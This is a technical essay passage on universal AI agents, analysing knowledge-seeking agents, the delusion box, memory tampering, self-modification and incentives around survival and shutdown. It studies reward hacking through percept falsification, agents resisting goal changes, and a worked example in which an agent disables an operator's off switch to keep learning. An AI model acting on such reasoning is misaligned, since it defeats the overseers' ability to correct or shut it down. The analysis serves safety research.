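Orseau et al. describe the second theorem as showing that the agent learns the true environment. Learning here means making accurate predictions, so several candidate environments may remain if they agree about everything the agent could see within its horizon. The guarantee also applies from the agent's actual history onward, so an agent that has burned a book can correctly predict what will happen when it looks for the book without ever learning what the book contained. Orseau et al. also claim that the agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, but this depends on what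 the agent can foresee before it acts.

### A prior with infinite entropy

The informal argument relied on the agent's initial uncertainty being finite, but the universal prior has infinite entropy. The environments in which a lamp first lights at step $n$, one for each $n$, are enough to show this. A program for such an environment has to specify $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, so the environment's weight is at least some constant divided by $n(\log_2 n)^2$.

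A candidate with a small weight $w$ contributes $w\log_2(1/w)$ to the entropy. For these candidates, the contribution is at least roughly a constant divided by $n\log_2 n$. The sum of these terms over all $n$ grows without limit, although extremely slowly, so this family alone makes the entropy infinite.

An infinite starting entropy causes two problems. A fall in entropy may be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. And an agent that counts all future steps equally may again face plans of infinite value that it cannot rank.

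Writing the value as a comparison of $\nu$ with $\xi$ avoids the first difficulty because this form never uses the entropy of the prior. A finite horizon avoids the second, and Leike and Hutter define the agent with one. By the entropy identity, the value of a plan is at most the entropy of the percepts it covers. If there are 256 possible percepts at each step, a ten-step plan has a value of at most 80 bits, even when the agent's total uncertainty is infinite. A discount sets a similar limit.

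The convergence argument still holds, with one more step. Some finite group of candidates holds all but a thousandth of the prior weight. The agent needs only a finite amount of information to learn which member of the group is true, or that none of them is, so the earlier argument covers the group. At each step, the candidates outside the group can add at most their share of the weight times the largest possible entropy of a percept. That share stays at a thousandth on average, and choosing a larger group can make it arbitrarily small.

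This argument gives no rate of convergence. An agent with a universal prior has an infinite amount it could learn, so it may stay curious for a very long time, even though the information available within its horizon eventually runs out in any one environment.

### Experiments in a small maze

Orseau et al. ran several toy experiments and reported that the agent behaved as expected. Aslanides made a more detailed comparison, implementing all three knowledge-seekers in JavaScript so that they run in a web browser. He believed his experiments were the first to compare universal agents in non-trivial settings.

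The environment is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75 when the agent is on it. The knowledge-seekers do not care about the reward itself, but it is part of their percepts, so they can learn from whether it comes.

No computer can average over every program, so Aslanides gave the agents much smaller sets of candidates. The simplest set contains one candidate for each possible location of the dispenser. As the agent walks around without receiving a reward, probability moves from the tiles it has visited to those it has not. The agents plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which works better for information gain than for Shannon surprise because a finite set of candidates limits how much the agent's entropy can change. With fifty equally likely locations, the limit is 5.6 bits.

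In one experiment, Aslanides added a tile that produces random observations and no reward. The Square-KSA and the Shannon-KSA stayed with the noise and did not explore, and their exploration curves are indistinguishable in his plot. The KL-KSA explored normally.

This is consistent with the entropy identity, but it is a fairly easy test of it. If the candidates differ only in the dispenser's location, they all make the same predictions about the noise tile, just as C and D do about the screen. The KL-KSA therefore expects no information gain from the tile from the start. A harder test would use an agent that first has to discover that the tile is random.

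The dispenser is itself a source of noise, which is relevant to a second result. In the maze with one dispenser, the Square-KSA and the Shannon-KSA collected considerably more reward on average than a version of AIXI with the same candidates. Aslanides found this puzzling and had no good hypothesis for it.

The entropy identity suggests part of an explanation. Suppose the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of fifty tiles. The first visit to a tile then has an entropy of about 0.11 bits and an expected information gain of about 0.10 bits, so the Shannon-KSA and the KL-KSA have almost the same incentive to search. Their incentives diverge when the dispenser first pays out. The KL-KSA then knows where the dispenser is and has nothing left to learn. For the Shannon-KSA, each further step at the dispenser has 0.81 bits of entropy, because the payment remains uncertain, while other tiles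 have none. It should therefore stay at the dispenser and collect reward as a side effect of seeking entropy.

This would explain why the entropy-seekers did well, but not why the AIXI variant did worse, since it also has a reason to stay at the dispenser after finding it. The planner may have contributed. In another run, Aslanides observed that the AIXI variant's horizon was too short to search the beginning of the maze systematically. He also found that an agent that knew the true environment never reached the dispenser when its search sampled too few futures. These experiments therefore test the utility functions and the planner together.

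The choice of candidates also changed the results. Aslanides also used a model in which the agent has a separate belief about whether each tile is empty, a wall or a dispenser. This agent learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds a dispenser, so it still has a reason to visit them. He reports a "remarkable difference in performance" between the KL-KSA and the entropy-seekers with this model.

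In one run with separate beliefs, the KL-KSA had gone deep into the maze by step 14. It first reached the dispenser at step 72, when several tiles were unexplored, and kept exploring. By step 200 it had long since visited every tile it could reach, but its beliefs about them were slightly uneven, so it could still learn a little by revisiting them.

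## Whether a knowledge-seeking agent falsifies its own inputs

Every percept in Aslanides's mazes came from the maze. A real robot has more control over what it perceives. It could cover its camera, play the camera a recording or rewrite the software that reads it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which universal agents would do such things if they could.

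They worried more broadly that agents find shortcuts their designers did not intend. In their example, designers want a robot to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that it scores best by turning in circles.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which stands between that world and the agent. The agent's action at each step has two parts. One is an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment. The other is a program, which goes to the box. The box runs the program on the percept that the inner environment has just produced, and the agent receives the output. If the inner percept is $x$ and the program is $d$, the agent receives

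$$y=d(x).$$

At the start, the box passes percepts through unchanged. The agent can then send it a program that swaps two symbols, plays back a film or outputs the same number whatever happens outside. The inner environment has no access to this program, so the box changes only what the agent perceives.

The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, and it must discover the box by exploring. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to give the box a high enough probability for their arguments to hold. This assumption matters for AIXI, which can stop exploring too early and might never discover that it has a box.

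### Reward, goals and predictions

A reward-seeker can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects if it does not use the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $pr+(1-p)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

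$$p>pr+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, the threshold is 2/3. At an average of 0.9 it rises to 0.91, so an agent that earns more from honest work has to be surer of the box before it switches. The agent can still reach the threshold for any average below 1, because further exploration can bring $p$ as close to 1 as necessary. Ring and Orseau compare the outcome to human drug use, except that this agent can still reason and receive information from the world. It only needs to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged.

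The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that a sequence of three observations would satisfy the condition, but that satisfying it without the box takes ten steps. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the box existing, using the box has an expected value of at least $p\times2^{-3}$, and working without it has a value of at most $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore use the box if $p$ exceeds 1/128, which is less than one per cent.

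The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. An ideal predictor makes at most about $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes in an environment whose prior weight is $w$. Suppose the environments containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8, and the true one has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent then needs about three mistakes to become convinced that it has a box, but might need a thousand to learn the details of the world outside. It therefore has the box print a sequence it can predict, because that leads to fewer mistakes. Both this agent and the goal-seeker have to replace their actual observations, so they stop receiving information about the world.

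### What Ring and Orseau argue about knowledge

The paper's knowledge-seeker, the Square-KSA, wants a history to which its mixture assigned low probability. If it sets the box to output a fixed sequence, every candidate environment with a box predicts that sequence, so the output cannot rule out any of them. In the example above, the mixture probability of the history would stay at 1/8 or more, and the agent's utility could not rise above −1/8. Observing the inner environment can also rule out candidates that have a box, so the probability can fall towards the weight of the true environment alone and the utility can approach zero. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box.

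Ring and Orseau present all four results as "statements" supported by "arguments" because they do not have theorems and proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeker also concerns an agent that already knows its environment. This agent uses the true environment to predict the results of its actions, but still scores each history by the original mixture. It therefore chooses the actions that would rule out the most wrong environments for an agent that did not know the true one. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. In their discussion they are less guarded, and say that the learning knowledge-seeker is the only one of the four agents that avoids constant use of the box.

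The choice of horizon leaves a gap in the argument. This knowledge-seeker cares only about what it will know a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose that number is ten and one look at a lamp would reveal everything there is to learn. Looking now and looking five steps from now are equally good, so the agent can spend this step on the box without losing any knowledge. At the next step, the deadline has moved one step later, and the same is true again. Depending on how it breaks ties, the agent could put off the look forever. The problem disappears if the world always holds more than the agent could learn before its deadline, because every wasted step then reduces what it will know by that time.

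The word "consistently" also matters, because a knowledge-seeker has a good reason to try the box. The box is part of the world, so the agent gains knowledge by learning whether it exists. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one half to the box's existence and faces a lamp that it knows to be off. It tries to program the box to report that the lamp is on. It will see a lit lamp only if the box exists, so the trial gives it one bit of information. Once the agent knows the result, repeating the trial gives it no more information.

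In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau warned against confusing the goal of seeking knowledge with the goal of predicting all possible futures. An agent that seeks to predict might jump into a trap where every percept is the same whatever it does, because its predictions would be perfect from then on. A knowledge-seeker has no such reason to jump, since it values what it learns rather than the accuracy of its predictions.

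### Simulating the box

Orseau gave a more general reason in the interview: "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that falsified its own percepts would already know what it had put into them, so it could not learn anything from observing it.

A search found no published proof that this holds for the KL-KSA, and the abstract of Orseau et al.'s 2013 paper lists no result on the delusion box. But the remark does lead to a short proof, given below, which applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, to Ring and Orseau's box. The proof is not theirs, and it assumes that the agent already knows how the box works.

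For any plan that uses the box, the agent could follow a second plan that leaves its percepts alone. Whenever it receives a percept $x$, it computes $d(x)$ itself and takes the ordinary action it would have taken if the box had shown it $d(x)$. The inner environment cannot read the box's program, so it responds the same way under both plans. By the end of the second plan, the agent knows everything the box would have shown it and also has the original percepts, so it knows at least as much about the inner environment as it would have with the box.

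The KL-KSA's value is the mutual information $I$ between the inner environment $\nu$ and the agent's percepts. Write $x$ and $y$ for the complete sequences of original and filtered percepts. Then

$$I(\nu;x)=I(\nu;x,y)=I(\nu;y)+I(\nu;x\mid y)\;\ge\;I(\nu;y).$$

The first equality holds because $y$ adds no information about the environment once $x$ is known. The term $I(\nu;x\mid y)$ is the information that the filter removed, and it is never negative. The inequality holds for the total information gathered up to any step of the plan, so it also holds under any discount that gives later gains no more weight than earlier ones.

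The table shows the value, in bits, of a first run of the test that distinguishes environment C from environment D, with various programs in the box.

| Program in the box | Entropy of the percept | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the result through | 1 | 0.531 |
| Swap 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Flip the result at random a quarter of the time | 1 | 0.119 |
| Always print 1 | 0 | 0 |
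| Print one of 256 symbols at random | 8 | 0 |

No program gives the KL-KSA more than the 0.531 bits it would get without the box. But the agent loses no information by swapping 0 and 1, because it knows about the swap and can reverse it. The proof therefore shows that the agent never gains from filtering its percepts, but not that it will never filter them. It has a reason to avoid a filter only if the filter destroys information that it could not recover in time.

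The same reasoning covers the entropy-seeking agents as long as the box's programs are deterministic. Such a program can merge two percepts into one but cannot split one into several. Merging two percepts with probabilities $p$ and $q$ lowers the entropy, and therefore the Shannon-KSA's expected utility. It also replaces $p^2+q^2$ with the larger $(p+q)^2$, which lowers the Square-KSA's expected utility. This extends Ring and Orseau's conclusion to an agent that is still learning about the inner environment.

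### Random programs, hard programs and side effects

The agents differ in the last line of the table. If the box has a source of random numbers, both entropy-seekers prefer its noise to the test, just as they preferred the screen. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the knowledge-seeker may refuse the box if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. Orseau's concession that noise addiction might count as self-delusion therefore applies to the agent that he and Ring had said would not delude itself. For that agent, a random generator in the box is better than a detuned television because it is always within reach.

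The KL-KSA does not have this weakness. A random program adds noise unrelated to the inner environment, so the inequality still holds. The agent resists the box for the same reason that it is indifferent to static.

An agent can simulate a program only if it has enough computation to run it. An ideal agent that gives the box a pseudorandom generator and chooses the seed knows every symbol that will come out. A real machine might ask the box for the digits of π starting at the trillionth and be surprised by each one. It would learn some arithmetic but nothing about its surroundings. A goal that rewards surprise could lead such a machine to keep setting itself problems like this. A trained system might also tamper directly with the curiosity bonus that its software computes.

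The proof also assumes that the box does not affect the inner environment. Suppose an agent observes a shy animal's burrow through a camera, and the animal comes out only when the lens is covered. If the agent covers the lens for an hour, it sees nothing during that time, but afterwards it can look at the animal's tracks. Simulating a covered lens would not have produced those tracks, because the animal would have stayed in its burrow. A knowledge-seeking agent may therefore blind itself for a while if it expects to learn more by doing so.

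An instrument such as a telescope changes what reaches the agent from the world, so it can provide information the agent would otherwise lack, whereas the delusion box only acts on a percept that was already on its way to the agent.

### When the memory is not safe

The simulation argument assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) and let the environment rewrite the agent's stored history.

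The agent can detect some forgeries, because a memory that contains an action it would never have taken in the circumstances must be false. But Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can get around this check. It could, for example, let the history grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. The agent chooses each action from the history in its memory, so the recorded actions are always ones it would have taken. After a thousand steps it remembers five hundred and cannot tell that any are missing.

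An agent with a trustworthy clock would notice if its history were too short. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still deceive a prediction-seeker or a reward-seeker infinitely often. Both can settle into behaviour that a program could predict, so the environment can supply a false history with the right number of steps and the right actions.

They argue that if a knowledge-seeker has a reliable clock, an environment can make only a finite number of changes undetected, because the agent never becomes permanently predictable. If it did, there would be a candidate environment that behaves like the true one as long as the agent acts as predicted, and differently as soon as it doesn't. The agent would never have ruled this candidate out, so it could always learn something from an unexpected action. By Orseau's convergence theorem, it would eventually take one.

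Again, this argument is not a proof. Orseau and Ring say they have not ruled out an environment that forges a history by mechanically rewriting the existing one, without predicting the agent's choices. A finite number of changes is also a weak guarantee, since a single change could replace everything the agent has learned.

If the agent can edit its own memory, it may also be able to fake progress. Suppose it runs the test in C and D, then erases the result and everything it concluded from it. Its beliefs return to one half each, and the next test is again worth 0.531 bits. Ten rounds would total 5.31 bits, although the agent had only 1 bit to learn.

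Whether a KL-KSA would want to erase its own memory depends on how its utility function measures information gain. If the function adds up the gain at each step, relative to the agent's beliefs at the time, erasing can raise utility because the agent can learn the same things again. If it compares what the agent will know at its horizon with what it knows now, erasing can only lower utility. The two measures are equivalent for an agent with perfect memory, but someone building a knowledge-seeker with writable memory would have to choose the second.

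### Goals that refer to the world

Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by falsifying its inputs, though he was "not 100% sure". Hibbard (2012) had already proposed a rival in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in which an agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes its utility from the state of things in that model.

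He illustrates the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. A delusion that showed him happy dogs would not satisfy this concern, because it would stop him from knowing how they really are.

In Hibbard's first formal example, the world has three on/off variables that run through a cycle of seven states. At each step there is a one per cent chance that one of the variables takes the wrong value and disturbs the cycle. The agent observes two of the variables, can overwrite both observations at any time, and scores a point each time it correctly guesses the third. If it overwrites its observations, it can extrapolate the cycle for a while, but it will miss the disturbances and its guesses will get worse, so it scores higher by leaving its observations alone.

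In the second example, a variable takes a new random value every four steps and otherwise stays the same. The agent has to guess its value one step ahead. If the agent watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it blinds itself, its average falls to 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of his claim for an agent that acts only once. They describe each state of the world as an inner state plus any delusion. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion doesn't affect the expected value, so an agent that wants a won position on the chessboard gains nothing by making its sensors report one. If a delusion can change a state's utility only slightly,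 the incentive to adopt one is also slight.

Everitt and Hutter also show how this approach can go wrong, using a utility function equal to the reward the sensor reports after any delusion has acted on it. The function looks like one of Hibbard's because this report is also part of the state of the world, but an agent with this utility would set its sensor to the maximum. The designer therefore has to base the utility on the right part of the world.

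Taken literally, then, Orseau's suggestion is too strong. Winning at chess is not a trivial goal, and an agent that wants the win itself cannot get it from a delusion box. Neither Hibbard's agent nor the knowledge-seeker values a percept that it knows it produced itself. Hibbard's agent learns nothing about the dogs from an observation it has overwritten, and the knowledge-seeker learns nothing about the inner environment from one it has programmed. The prediction-seeker also knows what it has programmed the box to print, but it values that percept because it can foresee it.

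I think a narrower version of the suggestion is right. Information gain has the same definition in every environment, so its designer does not need to describe anything in the world, while Hibbard's designer does. A utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy" requires the agent to find what corresponds to John Smith and his health in its learned model. Hibbard accepts that this search may fail, and that no one can define a model-based utility for an environment they know nothing about. He adds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that the agent needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one would have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

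The two goals can also work in sequence. Hibbard's agent needs a training period to learn its model. In his 2014 book, Hibbard suggests that the agent could use the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker during this period and then switch to its real goal.

The agents differ in what they do once they have learned how the world works. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world his agent then no longer needs to observe, since it can calculate everything that will happen. It would lose nothing by using the box. In a random world, such as the one with the disturbed cycle, it has to keep watching to know the current state. The KL-KSA has no reason to keep watching even in that world. Once it knows the rules of the cycle and the chance of a disturbance, the disturbances are noise to it, and it is indifferent between watching them and blinding itself.

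## Survival, shutdown and changes to the agent's own code

The theory places AIXI's reasoning outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can change what it knows by erasing its memory or change what it will do next by overwriting its program. Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser that such an agent can still foresee something like its own death. If an anvil crushed a robot's sensors and motors, which belong to the environment, the agent would receive no more information and have no more effect, though the way it computes would stay the same.

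Two companion papers removed this protection in stages. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let an agent rewrite its own code, which the environment could read but not change. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the code too, in the paper that introduced the delusion box.

### Storing the program in the world

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's program is a text stored in the inner environment, and an outside computer of unlimited speed runs it. At each step the program produces an action with three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a text for its successor. The environment returns a percept and the program that the outside computer will run next, which may be the agent's proposed successor, the old program, or something else.

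The original program takes this into account when it plans. Let $e$ be the percept, $c$ the returned program and $h'$ the history extended by the latest step. Leaving out the weights that set the horizon, the value of an action is

$$V(h,a)=\sum_{e,\,c}\xi(e,c\mid h,a)\,\big[u(h')+V(h',c(h'))\big].$$

Here $c(h')$ is the action that the returned program would take. AIXI's formula has a maximum there because AIXI always chooses its own next action. This agent has to predict what its replacement would do, and it judges the result by its original utility function $u$.

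*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates the future by the current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to swap its goal for an easier one. For the same reason, it has a motive to stop its designers from changing that goal.

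The most damaging replacement for an agent's code is a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and always proposes itself as its successor. Orseau and Ring's first paper, which compared reward-seeking, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking agents, introduced an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an extremely high reward for an agent that makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility-maximiser would accept, but if it was mistaken about the offer, it would end up with very little and could do nothing about it.

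A knowledge-seeker would want information in exchange for letting its code be changed. Take environments C and D again, which the agent can tell apart only by running a noisy test. Suppose someone offers to reveal which environment the agent is in and then replace the agent with a simpleton that never runs the test. The KL-KSA accepts, because the answer is worth exactly 1 bit to it and refusing is worth less, since no finite number of tests would make it certain. In a world with more to learn, it would refuse any offer worth less than what it could learn itself within its horizon.

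The outside computer is still partly dualist, because nothing in the world can slow it down or break it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes that computer and defines a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes, within its own limits of time and space. In the interview, Orseau described the resulting question as which initial bits, in a given block of memory somewhere in the world, would lead to the best expected future.

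### Reward-seekers as survival agents

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define an agent whose only goal is to survive. It scores 1 at each step when its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. This agent has some reason to explore, because knowing about dangers helps it avoid them.

Their Statement 5 is that this agent will still stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 doesn't affect the agent's program, while action 0 makes the environment delete the program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later stopped causing deletion, the agent would not find out. The argument reuses Orseau's proof that AIXI can stop exploring, with deletion in place of lost reward. The agent may even fail at its own goal. For example, if taking action 0 many times in a row would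 open a permanent shelter, the agent would never discover it.

Statement 6 concerns the reward-seeker. In a simplified case, the only two programs that can ever run are the reward-seeker and a simpleton that makes the delusion box output 0. An optimal reward-seeker sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, while a simpleton always receives 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility. Because the two agents also have the same horizon, they behave identically.

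The result applies to an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. If so, its incentive to survive never fades. With a discount factor of 0.9, an intact agent can expect a total of 10 from its box and a simpleton nothing, and this difference is as large after a million steps as at the start.

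The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder time, because using the box prevents them from seeing threats. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe state and use the box there. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach this state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering it leads to wrong predictions.

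### Whether the knowledge-seeker is a survival agent too

The box does not give a knowledge-seeking agent an endless supply of utility. Ring and Orseau write that the agent must still prevent the environment from modifying it, so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently, and that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". In Statement 7, they claim that the agent nevertheless cannot be reduced to a survival agent.

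They argue for this through a related agent, which seeks surprise and scores 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0, so that only an intact agent can be surprised. But an intact agent is not surprised at every step, so its utility differs from the survival agent's. (The printed argument has its two implication arrows the wrong way round, though the reasons given in words are clear.)

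This substitution weakens the argument, because a surprise-seeker with access to noise can behave almost like a survival agent. When it watches the screen of 256 random symbols, its best prediction is wrong 255 times out of 256, so it scores, on average, almost a full point for every step at which its program is intact. Ring and Orseau's argument can leave out such a screen because their environments are deterministic programs, but a real machine would have to deal with one.

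Once the KL-KSA has learned for certain that it is in environment C, it expects no further information, so it is indifferent to becoming a simpleton. A survival agent in the same position would still lose a point at every step by becoming one. The noisy screen does not change this.

The KL-KSA may be indifferent to replacement even when it still has something to learn. Its best policy in C and D is to run the test at every step, so a simpleton that always runs the test would collect the same information. The formula counts what the percepts reveal, whether or not the program receiving them could understand it. The agent would therefore prefer a replacement that explored better than it did, but it has reason to resist one that would collect less information.

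### What shutdown costs

Neither of the 2011 papers puts a number on this incentive, but the KL-KSA's definition supplies a simple bound. Suppose that shutdown means no more informative percepts, and let $F$ stand for everything the agent would perceive if it stayed on. What it loses by shutdown is the information that $F$ carries about its environment $\nu$:

$$I(\nu;F\mid h)=H(\nu\mid h)-H(\nu\mid h,F)\;\le\;H(\nu\mid h).$$

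The agent can therefore lose no more from shutdown than its remaining uncertainty. In C and D, that uncertainty is 1 bit at the start, 0.469 bits after one result of 1, and 0.095 bits after two. The uncertainty falls on average, but an unexpected result can raise it again.

Even a small loss from being shut down can be enough to make the agent resist. Suppose it has three steps left, and an operator may switch it off after the first. It can use the first step to run a test or to disable the switch. Disabling the switch teaches it nothing, but guarantees it the other two steps. The table gives the results.

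| Test results so far | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Gain from disabling the switch if shutdown is certain (bits) | Chance of shutdown above which the agent disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.211 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.120 | 33% |
| 1, 1 | 0.095 | 0.026 | 38% |

The gain from disabling the switch falls to an eighth of its initial size, but the agent's willingness to disable it hardly changes, because the agent must give up a test to do so and the tests lose value too. An agent that values only information will protect its ability to learn about as readily when it has a small fraction of a bit left to gain as it did at the start.

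The bound becomes useful when the agent's utility depends on something besides information. A penalty of 0.1 bits for touching the switch would deter the agent in the third row, but not in the first two, where disabling the switch gains it more than that when shutdown is certain. A penalty larger than the agent's remaining uncertainty is always enough, but the designer would have to know how uncertain the agent was and raise the penalty if that uncertainty increased.

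With a universal prior, the agent's initial uncertainty is infinite, so at first only the horizon limits how much information it could miss by being shut down. That amount still goes to zero in the long run, as the information available within the horizon runs out.

A Shannon-KSA in front of a noisy screen never reaches that point. Each look is worth 8 bits, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its future is always worth 80 bits. Its addiction to noise gives it a lasting interest in staying on, much as the delusion box does for the reward-seeker. A temporary shutdown matters less to any of these agents. With the same discount factor, a one-step pause reduces the value of the future by a tenth, provided the same opportunities are there afterwards.

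### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model death as the environment failing to return a percept, without making the agent's program part of the environment. The agent can't act until it receives its latest percept, so if none arrives, it never acts again. The unnormalised mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, and they interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

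They prove that a reward-seeker values this kind of death exactly as it would value entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. No one has to specify the zero, because the agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and steps that never happen add nothing.

Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on the sign of its rewards. With a reward of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, staying alive is worth 5 and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −5, while death is still worth 0. An agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that is certain to kill it in the first case and take it in the second. Normally, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change an agent's choices.

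Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, and nobody would have to specify when it should. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

Their theorems about sign concern rewards, but the same test applies to knowledge-seekers. The Square-KSA does badly on it because its utility is minus a probability, which is never positive. The table uses the agents' formulas to score one step of C, D and a third action that is certain to end the interaction. The second row adds 1 to the Square-KSA's utility.

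| Agent | Look at the screen | Run the test | End the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −0.004 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Square-KSA plus 1 | 0.996 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shannon-KSA | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| KL-KSA | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

The Square-KSA chooses to end the interaction. Looking further ahead strengthens this preference because each extra step adds another negative utility. Adding 1 to each step's utility doesn't change how the agent ranks the screen and the test, but it moves death from first place to last.

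Ring and Orseau evidently did not intend this. They state that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but they give their knowledge-seeker a utility of $-\xi(h)$, which lies between −1 and 0. Adding 1 would bring it into range. The added constant makes no difference in their model of mortality, because a simpleton goes on receiving percepts and every step still gets a score. In that model, the Square-KSA has a reason to avoid becoming a simpleton that sees only predictable percepts, since these would not lower the mixture probability of its history.

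The KL-KSA never strictly prefers death, because its value is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. But the agent is indifferent between dying and watching a screen it knows to be random.

Even this depends on how information gain is defined. The KL-KSA makes the same choices whether it measures information gain as a divergence or, as Leike does, as a fall in entropy, but only if the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the next step carries a 90 per cent chance of death, and gives the remaining 10 per cent to the step being safe. Surviving would leave it almost evenly undecided between the two, so its entropy would rise from 0.469 bits to 0.998. The agent expects to survive with probability 0.19, so the step is worth −0.10 bits if it counts the fall in entropy and +0.16 bits if it uses the divergence. An agent that counts the fall in entropy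 would therefore choose certain death over this step, because surviving the step would leave it more uncertain.

### Learning from having survived

An agent can observe its own survival but never its own death. Martin and colleagues show that this distorts its beliefs. Any risky environment has a safe counterpart with the same predictions, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief in the safe counterpart grows relative to its belief in the risky original.

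Suppose the two environments start out equally likely, and the original kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. After surviving ten steps, the agent gives the original a probability of 26 per cent. After fifty, the probability is about half a per cent, even if the original is the true environment and the agent has survived by luck.

With the universal prior, the agent's estimated probability of dying while following its actual course of action goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay put or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gains evidence that jumping is safe.

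These results concern beliefs rather than goals, so they also apply to a knowledge-seeker with the same prior. A KL-KSA that keeps running a dangerous experiment and surviving becomes more and more confident that the experiment is harmless. It then has less left to learn and less reason to take precautions.

### Whether missing probability means death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability represents death, and know of no strong arguments that it tends to coincide with a chance of dying. No algorithm can identify and remove every program that stops making predictions, so the mixture includes such programs. A program might stop because it is stuck in an endless calculation, which is not evidence about whether the agent will survive.

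They propose treating the shortfall as total ignorance instead. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations and values a plan by the worst case, a calculation called a Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the plan has the same value as under the death interpretation.

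The two interpretations can diverge if a reward of 0 is impossible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability is interpreted as death.

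Wyeth and Hutter note that the second plan is worth more under ignorance. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. The value $V$ of always taking action 2 then satisfies

$$V=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac{V}{2}\Big)+\tfrac12\times1,$$

which gives 4/3. The agent now prefers the action it would have avoided if it had taken the missing probability for death.

Wyeth and Hutter give the Square-KSA and the Shannon-KSA as examples of agents their framework covers, but do not work out how either would respond to a shortfall. When the Square-KSA is scored one percept at a time, its worst continuation is a percept it had predicted with certainty, which is worth −1. Ending the interaction then scores −1 instead of 0 and becomes the worst of the three actions in the table. Adding a constant to the utility no longer matters, because it raises the worst case of every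 plan by the same amount.

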